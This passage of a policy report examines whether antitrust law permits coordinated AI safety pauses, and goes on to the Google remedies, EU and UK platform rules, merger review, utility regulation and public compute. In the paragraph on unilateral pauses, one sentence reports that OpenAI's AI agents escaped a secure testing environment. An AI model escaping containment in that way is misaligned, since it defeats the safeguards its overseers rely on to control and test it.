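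Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendant can then show that the agreement also benefits competition, for example by leading to a better product. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way.

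Courts do not automatically condemn every agreement to limit output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), universities had limited how many of their American football games were televised. Although the universities lost, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason instead of condemning the limit automatically, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers would find it harder to use this argument, because each can sell a model without its rivals' cooperation.

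Losing such a case is expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a six-month pause made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 20 million customers, they would lose $240 million and the companies would owe them $720 million. Any one of the companies can be liable for the whole sum.

### A safety defence that failed

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", without deciding whether cheap engineering was dangerous. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so companies could not defend an agreement by saying that competition itself was harmful.

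This ruling is a serious obstacle to a joint pause, since the usual argument for one is that competition makes AI development too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But harm to outsiders is also the justification that fits the rule of reason least well. A developer can argue that a pause would make its models more reliable and therefore worth more to customers. Preventing an attack on strangers is a far greater benefit, but not obviously one to competition.

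### How the law applies to each version

| Version | Agreement between competitors? | Likely legal treatment | Main weakness as a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | No, if each developer really decides alone | Section 1 does not apply | Any developer can carry on |
| Auditor-run | Arguable | Easier to defend under the rule of reason, but still risky | Each developer must accept the auditor's decisions |
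| Contractual | Yes, in writing | May be illegal per se | Developers may refuse to sign because of the legal risk |

A voluntary slowdown is legally safe only while each developer decides separately. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter asking for the same restrictions, and each could see that the others had received it. The Supreme Court treated their matching responses as an agreement, even without proof that the distributors had discussed the letter. But similar behaviour alone is not enough to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the court dismissed a case against telephone companies because the plaintiffs had not given enough reason to think the companies had agreed on anything.

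A promise that one company makes alone can lead to an agreement with another. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the other project would presumably have to consent to the help, and that the arrangement could then count as an agreement to restrict output.

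Separate contracts with an auditor do not remove the antitrust risk. Apple signed individual contracts with five book publishers in 2010, and an appeals court later found that it had organised a conspiracy among them to raise e-book prices. An AI auditor would have a better defence, because it would be applying a safety test and would not profit from the pause. But Felstead says the arrangement still works like a joint restraint, since one developer's failed test reduces another's output. Stopping only the model that failed would be easier to defend, but another developer could then finish its own dangerous model before anyone tested it.

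A contract to slow down is the form of agreement most exposed to antitrust law, because a court could condemn it as a limit on output without examining the developers' reasons. Even if the court applied the rule of reason, plaintiffs could easily show initial harm to competition, since customers would get new models later. If the developers then showed that their products had become safer, the plaintiffs could reply that sharing test results, or delaying only the release of risky models, would have been enough.

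Felstead argues that an effective pause needs firm commitments, a duty to warn the other developers, inspections and consequences for cheating. These features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Developers can reduce the legal risk by making their promises vaguer, but they would then have less reason to trust one another.

### From an essay to a lawsuit

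The 2026 dispute began with Anthropic's essay, published on 4 June according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). Anthropic reported that its staff were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Internet Governance Project was sceptical, noting that humanity had survived the three years since the 2023 letter. But that is little evidence about the risk from AI that can design its own successors, which Anthropic said did not yet exist.

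In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Some senators were already working on a narrower measure. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that they had secured a limited exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. This was apparently an amendment that the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks submitted to the bill for 2027. Its title in the Congressional Record, "Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and AI Security Risks", suggests that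 it concerned joint work on security more than a general slowdown.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the developers' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman disagreed about the waiver, saying OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin work.

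Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation within days and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought new rules could keep out challengers while the exemption let incumbents cooperate. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

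A month earlier, in August, Ferguson had pointed to near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as evidence of healthy competition between model developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreement to slow down would reduce that competition.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress would reduce the value of subscriptions. They do not object to a developer slowing down on its own.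 Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not oppose the companies asking the government for regulation. The Supreme Court has protected such joint lobbying since 1961.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. They can compare Amodei's essay to the cinema chain's letter, since he publicly invited his rivals to cooperate and they publicly welcomed the idea. However, the exchange that Huamani describes included no common start date, trigger or penalty. Those omissions would weaken a pause, but they help the companies in court. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something, which may be harder because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's rankings only weeks later.

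Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (meaning building barriers against competitors) reports that the companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. If that is right, their request went further than Amodei's narrow waiver. The administration instead chose the voluntary White House Accord, which set no common pace of development.

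Some developers have since paused on their own. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its AI agents escaped from a secure testing environment. Anthropic paused releases of new advanced models on 30 November. Neither company needed an exemption to do this, though plaintiffs might cite a series of similar pauses as evidence of a hidden agreement.

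The two companies also acted together in December, after finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says the National Security Agency had asked both to pause this research. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Rivals can evidently coordinate some security work without a new exemption, but each company kept selling its models, so this was much easier than a joint halt in development.

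An official request would not have made a joint halt legal. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol together to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this was no defence, because Congress had not given those officials the power to exempt the companies. The waiver that Amodei wanted has the same problem, because even if federal agencies promised not to sue, customers and state governments normally still could.

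### Exemption, guidance, a statute or no change

The main argument for an exemption is that only Congress can give developers nearly complete protection. Felstead suggests two existing laws as models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, the companies would owe $240 million instead of $720 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to extend it to cover pauses linked to specific dangers, with a time limit and a review. The other model, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI would suit warnings about dangerous models better than a halt in development.

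Felstead wants any exemption to be narrow. The Republican senator Josh Hawley would refuse even a narrow one, saying "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. His concern is reasonable, because discussions about when to release a model could easily turn to prices or customers. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring government observers and published minutes, though developers might then be less frank about their models' faults.

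Agency guidance would be quicker. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, over the objection of Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. Developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

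The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* on 17 November 2026. The antitrust experts in it most often favoured guidance, and most opposed a formal exemption. One warned that even the agencies should not weigh safety against competition, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and because they might then weigh other political goals too. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing options give developers more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

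However, guidance does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. In 2014 the agencies said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law, but Congress still passed an exemption the following year. Guidance may therefore be enough for joint testing and warnings but not for a contract to stop developing products.

A binding law could instead require every developer to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Drug companies, for example, wait for official approval without needing to agree among themselves to do so. The law would also cover a developer that refused to join a voluntary pause, and elected representatives would decide how much risk to accept.

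The drawback is that Congress would have to define dangerous capabilities before anyone fully understands them, and a fixed threshold could soon be out of date. Congress could let an expert agency revise the tests, but companies would then lobby the agency. Writing in June, Felstead did not expect such a law soon. Although Hawley opposed an exemption, by mid-September he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

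Supporters of the present law can point to cases in which companies used public protection as a pretext. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's four largest carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay the technology it was meant to develop. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to vote at a meeting on fire-safety standards. The meeting rejected a proposal to allow plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. One of the steel pipe makers was sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that it was not immune from antitrust law, even though the vote was officially about fire safety.

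AI developers could have a similar motive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A pause that covered everyone would protect the leader's position. Anthropic would also have to forgo new products, so its interest in a pause does not prove that its fears were false. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

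It is unclear how much safety work current law prevents. Felstead suggests that fear of it may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released versions of each other's models in 2025, but protecting trade secrets would also have been a good reason. The case for guidance on joint testing is fairly strong because guidance would have little downside even if this fear turned out to be small. An exemption for joint pauses carries a greater risk of collusion and is harder to justify unless Congress also provides independent judges and inspections.

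### Pauses that cross borders

Anthropic's condition that developers in several countries take part adds to the legal problem, because an American exemption would not protect companies from European or Chinese competition law. Both can apply to agreements made abroad that affect European or Chinese markets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* compares such a pause to an extremely complex form of arms control.

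Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. AI developers who agreed to slow down would also be limiting innovation, although they would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one. European law does allow agreements that promote technical or economic progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, competition remains and the restrictions go no further than necessary. A short pause to fix a specific fault would meet those conditions more easily than an open-ended one.

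European officials may be hard to persuade. The EU's antitrust chief argues that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

China's Anti-Monopoly Law also bans agreements between competitors to limit output or the development of new products, with exceptions for technical improvement and the public interest. The law may matter less there, because the government can order Chinese developers to stop. American developers would still need a way to check that the Chinese developers had stopped. Without one, they might refuse to pause for longer than their lead, which is at most nine months by recent estimates. A treaty requiring each government to order its own developers to stop would remove most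 of the antitrust problem, but inspectors would need access to data centres that both countries treat as matters of national security.

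## What competition law, regulation and public investment could change

Governments can also act on the industry directly, by suing dominant companies, setting rules for them in advance or paying for alternatives. Lawmakers designed most of these tools for railways, search engines and phones, so a measure can achieve its purpose and still do little to change who can build frontier AI. A measure that lets more developers compete can also make development riskier, if they respond by racing each other.

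### The remedies for search

In an American monopoly case, a judge first decides whether the company broke the law and, if it did, later holds a second hearing on the remedy. Remedies can be structural, which means the company must sell part of its business, or behavioural, which means it stays whole but faces changes to what it may do.

Having ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search, Judge Amit Mehta ordered only behavioural remedies. His September 2025 opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), requires Google for six years to:

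- stop making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, the Chrome browser or its Gemini app
- give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how people use its results
- supply those competitors with search results and ads while they develop their own technology.

The government had also asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, which brings in about a fifth of American searches. He refused because an appeals court had told judges to break up a company only on clear evidence that its illegal conduct had sustained the monopoly. Google's contracts had helped sustain its monopoly, but so had its better search engine. Mehta also expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky", since Chrome depends on Google's systems for sign-in, storage and security.

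Google may still pay to be the default search engine, as long as the deals are not exclusive. It paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022. Judge Mehta feared that if he banned the payments, Apple would keep Google as the default anyway because customers prefer it, and Google would save the $20 billion. Smaller browser makers such as Mozilla might not survive the loss of income. State governments have asked the appeals court to ban the payments. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, they argue that without a ban Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

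Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. This gave him a reason to extend the remedies to Gemini, so that Google could not use its power in search to dominate AI. It also made him more willing to let the payments continue, because AI companies now had enough money to compete with Google.

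Mehta found the AI market "highly competitive", citing new entrants, plentiful capital and frequent changes in which model was best. Yet his findings also include OpenAI's estimate that it had about 85 percent of the American market in December 2024, with Gemini at 7 percent and Claude at 3. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 7,283, about four times the threshold for a highly concentrated market. He evidently gave more weight to how fast the market was changing than to market shares at one moment. AI had also helped Google, whose searches rose by 1.5 to 2 percent after it added AI-written answers.

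### The remedies for advertising

Google lost a second case in April 2025, over the technology that places ads on other companies' websites. It owns both the leading software publishers use to manage their ad space and AdX, an exchange that auctions that space. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two together. The government wanted Google to sell AdX and publish the code that picks the winning ad. She refused to order either in September 2026, according to *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026).

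Judge Brinkema called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google must instead make its tools work equally well with rival ad exchanges and share more auction data. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, notes that these duties last six years, though the government wanted 15. Montoya also notes that Brinkema criticised the government for not finding a buyer. Possible buyers had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. Digiday points out that Microsoft, an obvious candidate, would have faced its own antitrust review.

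AI had changed advertising technology less than search, but Brinkema thought "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could make a long breakup outdated before it was finished. Montoya objects that Mehta reasoned in much the same way about search, and that Google has since grown stronger in search. The Department of Justice had warned that behavioural rules alone would lead to "competition-by-decree", with the court supervising a company whose financial interests had not changed.

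In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called both decisions acts of cowardice. In the same interview, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University put more of the blame on the government's lawyers, saying they had not brought enough engineering evidence that a separation was feasible. He asked why separating the advertising systems would take so long if Gemini rewrites code as well as Google claims.

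Even forcing Google to sell its advertising technology business would have had little effect on who can build frontier AI. The business brings in about $30 billion a year, or 8 percent of Alphabet's revenue, and Google could have spent the proceeds on chips. The search remedies matter more. A phone maker can now install ChatGPT or Claude beside Gemini without losing Google's payments, and an AI developer that qualifies for Google's search data could use it to give more up-to-date answers. But the remedies don't give developers more compute. They also have little effect on safety, apart from the privacy risk of sharing data about people's searches.

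Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, including Meta, and that trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. In September 2025 the European Commission ordered Google to stop favouring its own advertising services and gave it 60 days to propose a solution. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* notes that the Commission could still eventually require a sale.

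Investigations of chip companies could affect AI developers more directly. Bologa writes that the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly examining Arm, which licenses the basic designs for many processors and has begun to compete with its customers in data-centre chips.

### Rules set in advance

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to large platforms whether or not they have been found to break antitrust law. The Commission can designate a company as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service. The service normally needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and the company needs at least €7.5 billion in annual EU sales or a stock-market value of €75 billion. Gatekeepers, which include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, must not rank their own products above rivals' or use business customers' private data to compete with them. Fines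 can reach 10 percent of worldwide sales.

The act does not list AI models among the services it covers, so it affects AI mainly through services that are listed, such as search engines and phone operating systems. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses. It is also considering whether chatbot companies are entitled to the search data that Google has to share with other search engines. These rules could help OpenAI and Anthropic reach customers, especially with personal agents.

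The EU's Digital Markets Act covers cloud computing, but its test based on user numbers suits cloud services poorly because a few large customers can account for much of a provider's business. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers anyway, aiming to finish in about a year. Designation would stop both companies from using what they learn as suppliers to compete with their customers, a risk Anthropic described in its prospectus. It would not require them to share scarce chips. The EU Data Act bans fees for switching between cloud providers from January 2027.

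Under Britain's regime, in force since January 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sets separate rules for each company it decides has "strategic market status", which requires lasting market power in a digital activity. It gave Google that status in search in October 2025. The decision covers the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of the AI answers while still appearing in ordinary search results.

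In July 2025 a CMA inquiry into cloud computing found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British customers' cloud spending, and recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status. The tailored rules this status allows can fit a cloud business better than the DMA's general list, but they take longer to write and give the company more opportunity to argue over each one.

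Opening up a platform can also create risks. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, points to the CrowdStrike failure mentioned earlier. Under a 2009 agreement with the Commission, Microsoft had to give other security companies the same deep access to Windows that its own security software had. An AI agent with deep access to a phone could do similar damage. However, the agreement required only equal access, so Microsoft could have limited access for all security software, including its own. The DMA also allows gatekeepers to take strictly necessary security measures.

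### Small companies that merger rules miss

Authorities decide which mergers to review mostly based on sales, which are a poor guide to a young technology company's importance. Under the EU sales test described earlier, a €350 million purchase of an ageing manufacturer could qualify for review, while a €12 billion purchase of an AI company with few sales would not. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face also falls outside the test because Hugging Face's sales are too low.

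The Commission tried to close the gap by accepting cases from national authorities. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not take cases that those authorities had no power to review themselves. Several countries then withdrew their request for a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI.

Italy can call in some smaller mergers. It did so when Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work efficiently among AI chips, and passed the case to the Commission. The Commission approved the purchase in December 2024, but Nvidia went to court to argue that there should have been no review. The ruling is due on 16 December 2026, according to Bologa. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may lose its main way of examining small but important AI companies. If Nvidia loses, their buyers will find it harder to know in advance whether they face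 a review.

Legislators could settle the matter by adding a test based on the purchase price. Germany already reviews some deals worth more than €400 million, and Austria some worth more than €200 million, provided the target does enough business in the country. Such a test would bring important purchases under review without letting officials freely choose which deals to examine.

Merger review can keep a promising company independent, but it cannot supply the money the company needs to develop the most advanced AI. It may also discourage investors who hope to sell their stakes to a larger company. Blocking a takeover could improve safety by preserving an independent source of testing tools, or reduce it by leaving a careless developer without a more careful owner.

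### The natural monopoly argument

Utility regulation starts from the idea that some markets work best with one supplier. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. In symbols, if C is the cost of production and the total output Q is split into Q₁ and Q₂:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs $2 billion and serving every customer costs another $5 billion. One developer could supply the market for $7 billion, but two would spend $9 billion because each would have to train a model. Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that AI often has this cost structure, and that user data add to a single supplier's advantage. The usual precedents for regulating such a market are electricity and water, where the government allows one supplier, or a few, but controls prices and quality and requires them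 to serve everyone on fair terms.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib respond in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. In the example, a second developer adds 29 percent to total costs, but it would add only 4 percent if serving customers cost $50 billion. Buyers might gladly pay that much more to have a choice. A developer that waits six months can also train an equally good model for far less. Similarly, they argue, the first railway line would not have kept its advantage for long if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

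Goldstein and Salib particularly oppose utility-style control of prices and products, because a regulator would have to judge which products deserved investment when even leading researchers disagree about what will work. They also cite the complaint that regulation often outlives the monopoly it was meant for, as it did on the railways after lorries began to compete. Even if the AI industry became a natural monopoly, they would do nothing for now.

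Their argument covers only AI models. They accept that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated, and don't claim to know how those markets will develop. Cloud computing is hardly a natural monopoly either, since it has three large providers and the lowest HHI of the supply-chain stages compared earlier. A better reason to regulate it is that a provider that also builds models has a conflict of interest. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant provider could give its own AI products lower prices or "preferential access to compute".

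### What utility rules would do to a cloud provider

Suppose a cloud provider has one million chips available. Its own AI laboratory wants 600,000, and two outside developers want 400,000 each. Without regulation, the laboratory can take all 600,000 and leave 200,000 for each developer. Under an equal-access rule that cuts every request by the same proportion, the laboratory gets about 429,000 and each developer about 286,000.

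A price rule could limit what customers pay. If a cloud provider charged $2.50 an hour for a chip and a regulator cut that to $1.50, a developer renting 286,000 chips all year would save $2.5 billion. But the provider would have less reason to build data centres, and the lower price would not relieve a shortage.

Making the provider charge its own laboratory the same price as outside developers would still let the company undercut them. Suppose the computing needed to answer a batch of questions costs the provider $5, and it charges $8 for it. If its laboratory sells the answers for $7, the laboratory loses $1 on paper, but the company as a whole makes $2. An outside developer that matches the $7 price loses $1 and has no profit on the computing to offset it.

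Structural separation would end this squeeze by putting the cloud business and the laboratory under different owners. In 1906, the US Congress similarly barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A strict version for AI would also stop cloud providers from owning shares in developers. Separation would make it harder for Google to design its chips and models together, as it does now. It could also leave two powerful companies in the chain, each adding a profit margin, as in the earlier example of a chipmaker and a cloud provider.

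If Google DeepMind were split from Google, it would have to buy computing power as a customer, like Anthropic. At $2 an hour for the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, the compute it used at the end of 2025 would cost about $28 billion a year. It could probably raise that much, but Google's advertising income would no longer protect it in a downturn.

Safety standards are also part of utility regulation, and they can conflict with equal access. A provider that must serve everyone could not turn away a reckless developer. If it could refuse customers on safety grounds, it might use that power against its competitors. An independent regulator would be better placed to decide which customers should be refused.

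| Rule | Likely effect on who can build frontier AI | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to chips | Helps developers that already rent on a large scale | Closer competition, and less power to refuse careless customers |
| Price limits | Helps developers that rent, unless providers build less | Small |
| Separation of cloud and models | Removes the provider's reason to favour its own laboratory, but adds no new developer | Uncertain, since the laboratory loses a rich parent and may release models sooner |
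| Safety standards | Fixed costs weigh most on small developers | The most direct benefit, if the tests are good |

### Public compute and public models

Governments can also pay for computing capacity. The table compares several programmes with the roughly $700 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to invest in 2026, or about $1.9 billion a day. Currency conversions are approximate.

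| Programme | Total budget | Time in which the five companies spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories (target, including private money) | €20 billion ($23 billion) | 12 days |
| US National AI Research Resource (2023 proposal, six years) | $2.6 billion | 33 hours |
| Canadian compute strategy (five years) | C$2 billion ($1.4 billion) | 18 hours |
| IndiaAI Mission (five years) | $1.25 billion | 16 hours |
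| Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer | £225 million ($300 million) | 4 hours |

None of these programmes could support a frontier developer for long. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, a year of compute and infrastructure would cost about $40 billion, more than 20 times the annual budget of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Public funding for AI models has been smaller still. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, to build open models for scientists. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in about a day and a half. Goldstein and Salib doubt that state-funded developers would achieve much, since private investment is already enormous and everyone is competing for the same few researchers.

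A model some months behind the frontier is much cheaper and can still make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers. Public compute can also help with safety at a modest cost. Testing models for dangerous behaviour takes far fewer chips than training them, and universities with access to public machines can do it without asking a developer for capacity. Public models carry a risk if governments release the weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

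### Government shareholdings

A government could also buy part of an existing developer. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. A tenth of Anthropic would cost about $175 billion at its market value after its first day of trading.

Such a stake would give the public a share of the profits but not necessarily any control. The American government took no seat on Intel's board, and Anthropic's founders would keep their majority of the votes on most matters. A tiny stake can bring more influence if it comes with special rights, as when a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and got one of its three board seats.

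Owning part of a company also gives a government a reason to regulate it leniently. If a government held 10 percent of a developer and a safety rule reduced the developer's value by $100 billion, the government's stake would lose $10 billion in value. The government might also favour that developer over its competitors. Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls the idea of government stakes in AI companies fundamentally unworkable. A fund with small holdings in many companies would reduce the conflict of interest. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and does not try to run the companies. But neither kind of stake would bring a new developer to the frontier.

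### Acting too early

Critics of early intervention think governments are trying to fix a market that has not settled. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) compares regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Barnett notes that Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones, and that by 2022 Google's free office software had almost caught up with Microsoft's, with 46 percent of users to Microsoft's 48 percent.

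Barnett sees the partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers as an efficient division of labour, in which the providers supply money and data centres and the developers build the models. Most developers work with several providers, so no single provider can easily shut out competitors. He argues that selling products together often saves customers money, and that economists accept the usual fear, that a company will extend its power from one market into the next, only in particular circumstances. He thinks weak copyright protection is a likelier market failure, because developers have trained models on other people's work without paying for it.

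ICLE objects to rules like the DMA because they ban whole types of conduct without asking whether each case does harm. After the act took full effect in 2024, Google removed direct links to its maps from some European search results, which made searching for a restaurant less convenient. Companies may also delay products, as Meta did with its social network Threads. ICLE adds that regulators tend to judge compliance by whether competitors are satisfied, which gives competitors an incentive to keep saying they are not. In AI, it fears that restricting the big technology companies would remove some of the strongest challengers. If antitrust cases are too slow, it would rather give the authorities more staff and faster procedures.

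Some of this evidence is selective. While Nokia and BlackBerry were collapsing, Google's share of American searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89 percent in 2020. Barnett's description of the partnerships fits the looser contracts of 2026 better than Microsoft's earlier exclusive deal with OpenAI. The critics' case is stronger for AI models themselves, because the leading developers have changed places too often for anyone to be sure which of them, if any, will gain lasting market power.

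### Acting too late

Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that slow enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets. The US government sued Google over search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and the appeals are still undecided. A comparable case about AI models could last long enough for the products on the market to change entirely.

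Delay can also weaken the remedy. Brinkema doubted that a breakup made sense, partly because appeals could last for years while the market changed. The longer a case takes, the easier it is for a company to argue that new technology has made a strong remedy unnecessary. Faster procedures would help, but a company facing a breakup will almost always appeal.

Whether to regulate early or wait for the courts depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose an early rule costs the public $1 billion a year in lost convenience and innovation. Without it, a monopoly might form and cost $10 billion a year for the six years a court needs to end it. Over those six years, the rule would cost $6 billion and the monopoly $60 billion, so a rule that reliably prevents the monopoly is worth having if the chance of one forming without it is above 10 percent. If the rule cost $5 billion a year, that chance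 would have to be above 50 percent.

This favours starting with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as reviewing more mergers, limiting exclusive contracts and stopping cloud providers from using their customers' private data. The case for separating cloud businesses from AI laboratories is weaker for now, because a breakup is expensive and hard to undo, and there is little public evidence that providers have deprived outside developers of chips.

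Barnett and ICLE are mainly concerned with competition, where a late remedy can still lower prices. Compensation after a catastrophe would achieve much less, so a government could accept most of their case against early antitrust action and still require safety tests before developers release their most capable models.
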